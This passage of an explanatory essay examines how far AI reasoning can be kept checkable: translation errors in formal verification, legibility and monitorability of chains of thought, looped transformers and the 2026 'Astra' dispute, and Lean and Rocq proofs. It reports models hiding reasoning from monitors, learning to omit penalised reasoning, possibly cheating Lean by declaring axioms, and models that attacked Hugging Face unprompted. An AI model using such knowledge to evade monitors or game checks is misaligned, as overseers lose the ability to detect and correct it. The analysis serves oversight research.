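Only Perrier's system consistently withholds an answer when the reasoning fails its test. Users of VeryTrace or ProofSketch would have to look at the certification status as well as the answer.

### Translation errors

A solver receives only the formal text, so it can't compare that text with the original. It can report a syntax error, an unknown name or a contradiction, but a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning may cause none of these. If a model translated the refund policy's 30-day limit as starting from the order instead of the delivery, the solver would reject some refunds that the policy allows, even though each derivation followed correctly from the formal rule.

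One problem Liu and colleagues translated is about a shirt on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price and concludes that the original price was $36. If the model had mistranslated "60% off" as "60% of", the statement would have used 0.6 and concluded that the original price was $24, and Lean would have accepted a proof of that too.

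These errors are common. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the valid Lean statements as poor translations, although that is a small model's rating. Ramírez and Alvarez used a stricter measure, comparing each translation with a reference version. Before repairs, 26% of Qwen's translations and 6% of those by Gemma 3n, another small model, passed every part of the comparison. The solver could run 93% of Gemma's translations, but only 11% gave the right answer.

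Repairs raised the share of fully matching translations to 94% for Qwen and 29% for Gemma. The solver's answer was almost always right when the translation matched, but otherwise it was wrong every time for Qwen and 88% of the time for Gemma.

Requiring the model to cite its source did not prevent the errors. Nearly 99% of the constraints in Qwen's unrepaired translations cited a passage that was in the puzzle, but the translations captured fewer than half of the constraints they should have.

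People also make translation errors. FOLIO includes formal versions of its problems written by human annotators, and Ni and colleagues ran these through a theorem prover. Of the 203 problems, 154 produced the expected label and another 10 did so after automatic repairs, but 39 remained unresolved. Some of the 39 may have a wrong label rather than a wrong translation. The 10 repairs may also be wrong, because the program stopped as soon as it got the expected label, and a translation with the wrong meaning can produce that label too.

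Researchers could find these errors because they had the right answers or a reference translation, which an overseer usually lacks. Asking a language model to rate translations is a weak substitute. Zhong and colleagues had a model rate them from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.7 when VeryTrace had judged a solution correctly and 7.6 when it had not.

VeryTrace's precaution against biased translation is more promising. A translator who has read a faulty solution may leave out the constraint that the solution violates. VeryTrace therefore has a model write down the facts and constraints from the problem alone, before the reasoning is translated in a separate request. This raised the success rate on the easiest planning tasks from 88% to 95% compared with translating everything at once, but slightly lowered the score on family relationships.

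### Beyond puzzles and school arithmetic

Researchers chose many of these problems because they fit the language. Ramírez and Alvarez, for example, kept only puzzles their language could represent. A conventional program translated all 120 without a language model, and the solver then got every one right. Such puzzles are useful for measuring translation errors, but they are of little use for testing how well a model translates texts that no fixed program can.

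In VeryTrace, a program carried out a smaller share of the checks on computation steps in less mathematical subjects. It did 80.7% of these checks in the mathematics competition, between 62% and 71% in robot planning, and only 2.8% for the stories about families, where a language model judged the rest.

The low figure for families is partly due to the notation. Kinship is easy to formalise. One rule can state that a father's sister is an aunt, and even an extension of EL can express it as a chain of roles. VeryTrace has no built-in rules about families because its designers wanted one notation for every subject. Someone could add them, but would then have to write rules for each new subject too, much as SNOMED CT's editors do for medicine.

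Open-ended work often mixes checkable content with judgements. A program could check the totals, delivery dates and eligibility rules in a report that recommends a supplier, but the report may also claim that the supplier is reliable or that a risk is acceptable. A model can put those claims into a formal language only by inventing terms like `unreasonable_to_refuse`, so a valid proof of the recommendation would depend on unchecked judgements.

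Better models will probably make fewer translation errors, but they may also gain less from the checks. In the mathematics competition, VeryTrace raised Llama 3.3's score by 23 percentage points and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's by only 7. But the Qwen model did the translating and judging in both cases, so Llama may have gained more from a stronger model's corrections than from the notation.

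## Studies of models whose reasoning must stay readable

The mildest restriction on a model's private reasoning is to require only that it be in ordinary language. The model doesn't have to follow a formal grammar, and an overseer can read the chain of thought without translating it. The gain is smaller than with a formal language, because no program can check such a text as it would check a formal proof. The drawbacks are often small too, though they depend on which language the model has to use. A more serious problem is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing anything.

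### Keeping to one language

Models that know both English and Chinese often start switching between the two while reasoning when they are trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tried to prevent this in its R1 model by adding a reward for staying in one language, but the reward slightly lowered accuracy. That loss led Li, Xin and colleagues to test whether the switching itself helps (*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

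QwQ-32B-Preview, an open Chinese model, switched languages on 77.4% of 500 competition mathematics problems given to it in Chinese, about seven times per problem on average. An earlier model from the same family, which had not gone through this kind of reinforcement learning, switched on only 8.8%. Some of the switches look sensible. The English word "undefined" is a single token, while the two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". Other switches happened when the model was stuck, and these often didn't help.

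Li and colleagues then masked the English tokens so that the model had to reason entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy on the competition problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same mask raised its accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the model was better at these problems in Chinese but kept drifting into English without the mask.

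If the overseer reads English, requiring the model to reason in English would probably lower its score by much less than 5.6 points. The model left English on only 0.6% of the English problems, so the rule would almost never have applied to them. Without constraints, it also scored about equally well in both languages. Translating the Chinese problems into English first should therefore have kept the reasoning in a single language with little or no loss in score.

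It is also unclear how well DeepSeek's reward worked. In tests by Li and colleagues, the version of R1 trained with the reward mixed languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for the version trained without it, which contradicts DeepSeek's own account. The difference may be due to the researchers always taking the model's most probable next token when generating replies.

The choice of language matters more than the ban on mixing. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in six languages about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one experiment, a mask limited the reasoning to a particular script. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, models did worst when limited to the question's own script and much better in Latin or Chinese characters. Latin script raised accuracy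 on the Hindi puzzles by between 44% and 115%, depending on the model.

So a restriction can help if it pushes a model towards a language it reasons well in. But someone who reads only Hindi has to choose between reasoning that they can follow but that is often wrong, and better reasoning that somebody has to translate for them. Wang and colleagues also decoded the models' internal layers and found roughly the same mix of scripts there as in the written reasoning. This suggests that mixing reflects how these models process a problem and is not just a habit of style.

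### Illegible reasoning and a faulty host

Requiring readable reasoning seemed to have a much larger downside in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), a study of reasoning that no reader could follow in any language. Jose had an AI judge score the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. R1 and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Reasoning became less legible on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger models.

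Jose then cut off the reasoning where it became too illegible and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. If the illegible text contributed that much, a rule requiring readable reasoning would greatly reduce accuracy.

There are two problems with this conclusion. The first is that R1's gibberish disappeared when another researcher reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. With the host Jose had used, about 20% of R1's attempts received an illegibility score of 7 or more. With the new one, none scored above 5. R1's error rate also fell from 40% to 29%, with the largest drop, from 78% to 48%, on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. The most likely explanation is that the first host was running the model badly, and that this damaged both its prose and its answers.

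Jose has accepted that this undermines some of the paper's claims. The QwQ results may depend less on the host, but nobody has established that.

The other problem would remain even if every host had run its model perfectly. Cutting out the illegible parts of a model's reasoning also removes any work they contain, so a drop in accuracy would not show that illegibility itself helps. To measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping reasoning legible, researchers would have to compare illegible and legible reasoning on the same questions. Jose's paper includes something close to this, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, and reports very little overall correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether it was right.

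### Legible to a weaker model

Text in flawless English can still be hard to follow if the writer skips steps. This matters in monitoring, where the reader is often a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much use a weak model can make of a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

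Their main measure is how often a weak model answers a question correctly as it is shown more and more of a strong model's chain of thought. If the chain has ten steps, the weak model tries to answer after seeing the first step, then after the first two, and so on. If it answers correctly from the third step onwards, it succeeds in eight of its ten attempts and the chain scores 80%. If the strong model doesn't include what the weak model needs until the last step, the weak model succeeds only once and the chain scores 10%. A chain could also score well by giving away the answer early, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only the parts before the answer first appeared. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

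This table gives the results for seven of the twelve models, with rank 1 as the best:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weak models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

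Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the best-performing and most efficient models are the least useful to weak ones. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, since it was the most accurate model and ranked second to last in usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate and ranked first. Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.39, so more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful, with many exceptions.

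The more obvious trade-off in the table is with length. The four models that rank highest for usefulness are also the four wordiest. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average and Gemma-3-12B only 686. The correlation with accuracy barely changed when the researchers controlled for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. But a developer who pays for every token has a reason to train models to be brief. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of frontier models, also found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Legibility may therefore carry its own version of OpenAI's "monitorability tax".

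The measure does not directly test whether an overseer can notice unsound reasoning, which is an important limit on its use as a guide to oversight. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all of the strong models had solved, so a high score means that sound reasoning helped a weak model reach the right answer. In a separate test, they found that the measure gave some indication of how well weak monitors could verify solutions in mathematics and logic, but was less informative when the reasoning depended mainly on facts. A weak monitor can retrace a calculation if every line is there, but extra detail will not show whether a chemical has the boiling point stated in the text.

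### Training models to be understood

Developers can try to make a model's reasoning more legible through training. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues did this with a *prover-verifier game*. As Roytburg and colleagues describe it, a weak verifier learns to reject bad answers that a stronger model, the prover, writes to mislead it. The prover also practises writing correct solutions that the verifier will accept. Because the verifier is weak and has been trained against misleading answers, the prover does best with solutions that a limited reader can check. However, a model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one trained to be both correct and checkable.

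The game restricts the submitted solution more than the prover's private reasoning. A model could reason however it liked and then write a checkable solution. This might reduce the loss, much as models did better when they reasoned in prose before filling in the JSON, but the overseer would be reading an explanation instead of the original reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift (2026)* reports that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make a chain of thought more monitorable, even when that isn't a goal of the training. According to the paper, this happens because training narrows the model down to fewer and more predictable patterns of reasoning, and because the model pays more attention to the question while it reasons. The improvement was negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Letting the model write at greater length during training could also reduce it, even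 when performance rose.

The same paper found that monitorability at test time was consistently lower on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise found more language mixing on harder puzzles. The 2025 position paper on monitoring argued that hard tasks force a model to write more down. That may well be right, but an overseer can't count on the extra text being as easy to use as the text from easier tasks.

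Penalising a model whenever its reasoning looks bad can make the written reasoning less truthful. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains that the model may learn to leave such reasoning out while behaving exactly as before.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. It depends on how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's own output, which they measure by *mutual information*. For a given prompt, this is:

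`information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought`

Suppose that a model receives the same risky request many times, and complies half the time and refuses half the time. An observer who knows only the request has one bit of uncertainty about what the model will do, as with a fair coin. Reading the chain of thought removes the whole bit if it always makes clear which way the model will go, and removes none of it if the chains before a refusal look just like the chains before compliance. An intermediate case would be two equally common kinds of chain, one leading to a refusal 90% of the time and the other to compliance 90% of the time. Reading the chain of thought would then remove about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and leave about 0.47.

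Nobody has to label reasoning as good or bad to calculate this, and no monitor takes part in the training, so the model is not learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and a third had been trained on synthetic documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped with models whose monitorability had not been reduced beforehand. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the chain of thought, and the chain of thought had more influence on the final answer.

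A high score on this measure is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee it. If a chain of thought contains no information about what the model will do, even a perfect monitor can't use it to predict the model's behaviour. But the information may be there in a form the monitor can't extract, just as a diary in private shorthand can be a full and honest record of someone's plans but useless to a reader who doesn't know the shorthand. The formula gives English no advantage over shorthand. The reward encourages the model to include relevant information, and a requirement to write in ordinary language would complement it by making that information readable.

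### Computing more before writing

All of this assumes that the model writes its reasoning down. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique called *recurrent depth* that would let it reveal less of its thinking.

The *depth* of a model is how many steps of computation it can do in a row before it has to produce a token. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends information through some of its layers several times. Suppose a model has 100 layers and uses the middle 20 four times. Each token then gets 160 layers of computation (80 layers once and 20 layers four times), although the model is no larger. This is attractive because a smaller and cheaper model can do the work of a bigger one.

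The main argument for monitoring the chain of thought is that a model has to write down a result from its later layers before its earlier layers can use it. Looped transformers weaken this argument because they pass the result straight back to the start of the loop as a list of numbers, which an overseer cannot read like a sentence.

In an idealised task of 1,000 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes, so it has to write something down at least nine times before it answers. A model with 200 layers needs five passes and has to write at least four times, while one with 1,000 layers need not write anything before its answer. Real models write far more than the minimum, partly out of habit, but an overseer can rely only on the minimum.

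Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, want to go much further in this direction and hope to build models with ten million layers. They note that frontier models still have around 100, about the same as GPT-3 six years earlier. They regard writing the reasoning out as text as a poor substitute for depth. Their experiments with small models suggest that greater depth can already reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.6, and they project a factor of 3.1 for training runs a million times larger. Such a large extrapolation could easily be wrong. If it holds, though, a company that keeps its models shallow so that people can read their reasoning would need about three times as much computation for the same result, a far greater disadvantage than losing a few points to a ban on mixing languages.

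### The dispute about Astra

The report about Astra alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best known, wrote that if it was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words.

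*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) collected more of the criticism. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave an example of what was at stake. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

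Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. If OpenAI used a little recurrence and gained an advantage from it, its competitors might use more, until no one could read any of the reasoning. Evidence that Astra's reasoning is still legible doesn't address this concern.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. He expected monitoring to become more difficult, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report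 how monitorable their models are.

His figure is partly reassuring, because GPT-4 could do little in a single pass and, as Hashim observes, a model with at most twice its depth must still write down much of its reasoning. But in the idealised task above, doubling the depth roughly halved the number of times the model had to write something down. The figure also describes only one model at one moment, and isn't a commitment by OpenAI or anybody else to stay below a particular depth.

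Two days after the first report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. In the company's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour when the model misbehaved. OpenAI warned that if future generations showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. A researcher then at OpenAI said that the monitors the company uses in practice, which have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning, still worked reliably.

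In the system card, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence and denies that changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought caused it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is responsible. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and retraces its steps less often, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In OpenAI's previous generation of models, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was less interpretable.

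That is a good argument against treating every short chain of thought as a sign of hidden reasoning. But an overseer still has less to read when the chain is short, whatever the reason.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, argues that intelligence can't be the whole explanation because the decline is too large to fit earlier trends. Its main example is a UK AI Security Institute test of how well models do mathematics without a chain of thought. The result is a *time horizon*, the time a person would need for problems as difficult as those the model can handle. The commentary's author would have expected between five and nine minutes for a model of Astra's general ability, but the estimate was about thirty. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the figure. If the figure is even roughly right,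 an overseer may now have no written reasoning to read for some problems that would take a person half an hour.

The system card also reports a sharp rise in *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. For chains of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. OpenAI considers low controllability desirable because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it.

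This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict the language of private reasoning. A model can reason in short numbered sentences, or in a small formal language, only if it has considerable control over how it writes its chain of thought. GPT-5.5 Thinking would hardly ever have complied with such a request. Astra might comply more often than not, but that control also gives an overseer less reason to believe that the chain of thought is an honest record. Restricting the submitted argument avoids this problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how much control the model had over its wording.

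### Better prediction, less writing

In November 2026, OpenAI returned to the question of how training affects monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues measured this indirectly, through a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its controllability. They found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower *perplexity* in the base model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

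Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model gave the next two words of a document probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

Lower perplexity might go with more silent reasoning because predicting some text requires calculation. If a document contains "17 × 24 =", the next token depends on the product, and the model has to predict it without writing out any steps. A model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at mental arithmetic. This happens whether or not anyone intends it, and well before the stage of training at which a developer could reward readable reasoning.

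The study gives some support to both sides of the argument about Astra. Lower perplexity is close to what OpenAI meant by greater intelligence, and Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. But architecture also mattered, as did other choices that developers make in training. A developer therefore can't assume that a new design is harmless just because the reasoning that still appears is in good English, though the study doesn't prove that looping caused Astra's decline. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

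*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. This evidence is correlational, and better models differ from worse ones in many ways besides perplexity. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the properties that make models monitorable, which the team tracked while testing frontier models for the UK's AI Security Institute before their release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

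A rule about the language of private reasoning can't reverse this trend, because it applies only to what a model writes. A developer could follow the rule while each new model wrote less of its reasoning. To keep the reasoning visible to an overseer, the developer would also have to limit how much computation a model can do before it writes, perhaps by capping its depth, and would probably have to accept a less efficient model.

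Outsiders can't tell how far the trend has gone unless developers publish measurements. The position paper asked for reports on monitorability, and Constantin notes that the European Union's code of practice already has developers file them with the EU's AI Office. draganover wants every frontier company to publish the perplexity of its base models and their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. An overseer could use those figures to estimate how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write down any of its reasoning.

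## Mathematics and software: free search followed by a formal check

An overseer who can't reliably read a model's private reasoning can still require a formal proof of the result. Companies now do this routinely in mathematics and increasingly in software. The model can search for an answer by any method, and only its final argument has to be in a formal language.

### A small checker for a very expressive language

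Most of these proofs are in Lean or in Rocq, an older proof assistant of the same kind. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if m is twice some number and n is twice some number, then so is m + n. The last three lines prove it by naming the two halves a and b and giving a + b as half of the sum. `omega` is a program that searches for proofs in simple arithmetic. Nobody has to trust it, because Lean's kernel checks any proof it finds. If a model had offered a × b instead of a + b, `omega` would have found no proof and Lean would have reported an error.

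Lean is at the opposite extreme from EL. Its users can define infinite sets, functions of functions and entirely new kinds of object, so no program can decide which Lean statements are provable. Proofs can still be checked, because the kernel only receives finished ones. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that a model can safely hallucinate nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again.

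The Ethereum Foundation explains that anyone can declare a statement to be an *axiom* in Lean, and the kernel then accepts it without proof. A model could therefore cheat by declaring the theorem it had failed to prove. This is easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.

### Searching in Lean and searching in prose

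Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, searched for proofs inside Lean. During training, each proof that Lean accepted made the system more likely to repeat the kinds of step that led to it. DeepMind tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A separate program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

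A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, by writing ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit. Harmonic, a startup, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with a system that sketched its ideas in prose and wrote its final proofs in Lean. All three systems failed on the same problem. Harmonic's result makes it less likely that Lean explains AlphaProof's lower score, but it doesn't show how much Lean affects performance, because the three systems differed in their models, training and computing power.

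General-purpose models have since moved beyond contest problems. In May 2026, one disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry, and a group of mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the model was not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies.

In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the *local smoothing conjecture*, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Waves can become extremely concentrated for an instant, but the conjecture implies that they are much less concentrated at a typical moment. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October, and its Lean version was ready the next day. The key idea was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI published both the model's prose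 proof and the Lean version.

This sequence suggests that the model searched in prose and that Lean was used afterwards as a check, though it doesn't rule out some use of Lean along the way. Anthropic reports that its model Claude has written many of its recent proofs in Lean while still working them out. Claude seems to use the unfinished Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it might run a numerical simulation. A formal language can therefore help with a search even when nobody requires it.

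To measure how much requiring every step to be in Lean would hinder a model, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems twice, once with that requirement and once with Lean used only at the end. The Olympiad results are a poor substitute.

### What it takes to formalise a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best documented case. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles needed about a year to repair. The published version is 129 pages long. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising the proof in Lean, a project they expected to take years.

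Claude did it in 11 days in 2026. The result is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. That is about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, though much of it presumably covers earlier work that Wiles could cite. Dozens of copies of Claude worked together and produced about six billion tokens. The only mathematical help from people was occasional instructions about which part to tackle next.

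People also had to organise the work. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that mapped how the theorems depended on one another and described each theorem in ordinary language.

Formalisation is quickly getting cheaper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors, but that by November Anthropic could repeat the Fermat formalisation in 30 hours. With three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers also took three days to formalise a theorem about writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes.

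Some comparisons exaggerate the savings. Thakker reports in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (2026) that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 17 hours to verify in Lean. Thakker compares this with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and concludes that the effort required has fallen by a factor of about 10,000. But the older figure measures human work, while the new one measures elapsed time. If 100 agents had worked on the Lean version, 17 hours would amount to 1,700 hours of work. OpenAI executives told reporters that finding the proof had taken roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Even so, a formal check now delays a result by hours or days, which is a short delay for a result that might otherwise take referees months to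 judge.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A sceptic can skip nearly all of the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, because the kernel has accepted them and they use only the three standard axioms. The sceptic still has to confirm that the theorem at the end is the right one. A program found that its statement matches the one already in Mathlib. The statement is a single line about whole numbers, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check.

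Mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, they agree on what it means, and it doesn't change while a model is looking for a proof. Few claims outside mathematics have these advantages, and a developer can't obtain them by choosing a better formal language, because they come from the subject.

Even in mathematics, a valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, or about 156 (Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third). By then, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so some could have been mistranslated. OpenAI had also withdrawn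 three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics, but the repairs show that prose proofs can hide errors that a Lean proof of the intended statement would have ruled out.

A certificate may also cover less than people assume. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on *exotic* four-dimensional spheres, which are topologically the same as the ordinary one but have a different smooth structure. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture rules them out, so a single example is enough to refute it. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many. Someone who hears only that Lean checked the result could easily assume that it checked all six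 papers.

The October announcement also included a physics result about the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI had Lean proofs for its results in mathematics and computer science, but for this one it turned to a group of eminent physicists. Part of their job is presumably to judge whether the mathematics describes the right physical theory, which a proof checker can't do.

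### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Most software has no exact statement of what it should do, and writing one can be as hard as writing the program. The project described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, avoided most of that work by starting from existing tests.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs *fuzz tests* on open-source libraries. Each test feeds a library a stream of semi-random inputs and reports any crash. The implicit claim is that no input will ever crash the program. Anthropic turned this claim into a theorem about the compiled code and asked Claude to prove it.

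EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 test programs from 123 libraries. The proofs establish that each program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

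They are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a much higher total of a billion.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This may be the project's most useful result. However, where Claude had to repair the code first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still running the old one isn't protected.

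Anthropic compares the work on the 123 libraries, which took a few weeks, with the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which took about 20 person-years. However, the seL4 team proved something much stronger: that roughly 10,000 lines of C do what a detailed specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash, so an image library that turned every photograph upside down would still pass. In at least one case Claude proved more, showing that the decompression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. Verification does take less effort than it did, but the ratio of 20 years to a few weeks overstates the reduction.

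The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of the computer, in which each program runs as a single thread under Linux on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. The model does not cover faulty hardware or errors that arise only when several threads run at once.

### Bugs outside the theorem

Such gaps matter in practice, as a compression library written in Lean illustrates. One of its main theorems, quoted by kirancodes.me, amounts to this:

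```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data) = data
```

The proofs guarantee that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a weekend-long attack on the library by a Claude agent. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is strong evidence that verification works. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs to run.

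The theorem is also weaker than it looks. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it perfectly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the examples above support it. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and the exercise worthwhile, but object to treating it as proof that the software is now correct.

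The closest thing to a direct comparison of free and formal reasoning by the same models comes from Category Labs, which builds blockchain software. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when they had to write Rocq proofs about the code. This is plausible, because a reviewer can skim over an unusual case, whereas a proof is unfinished until it covers every case. But this is only one company's impression, and writing a proof takes far more computation than reading code. A model might have found some of the same bugs if it had spent as long on an informal review.

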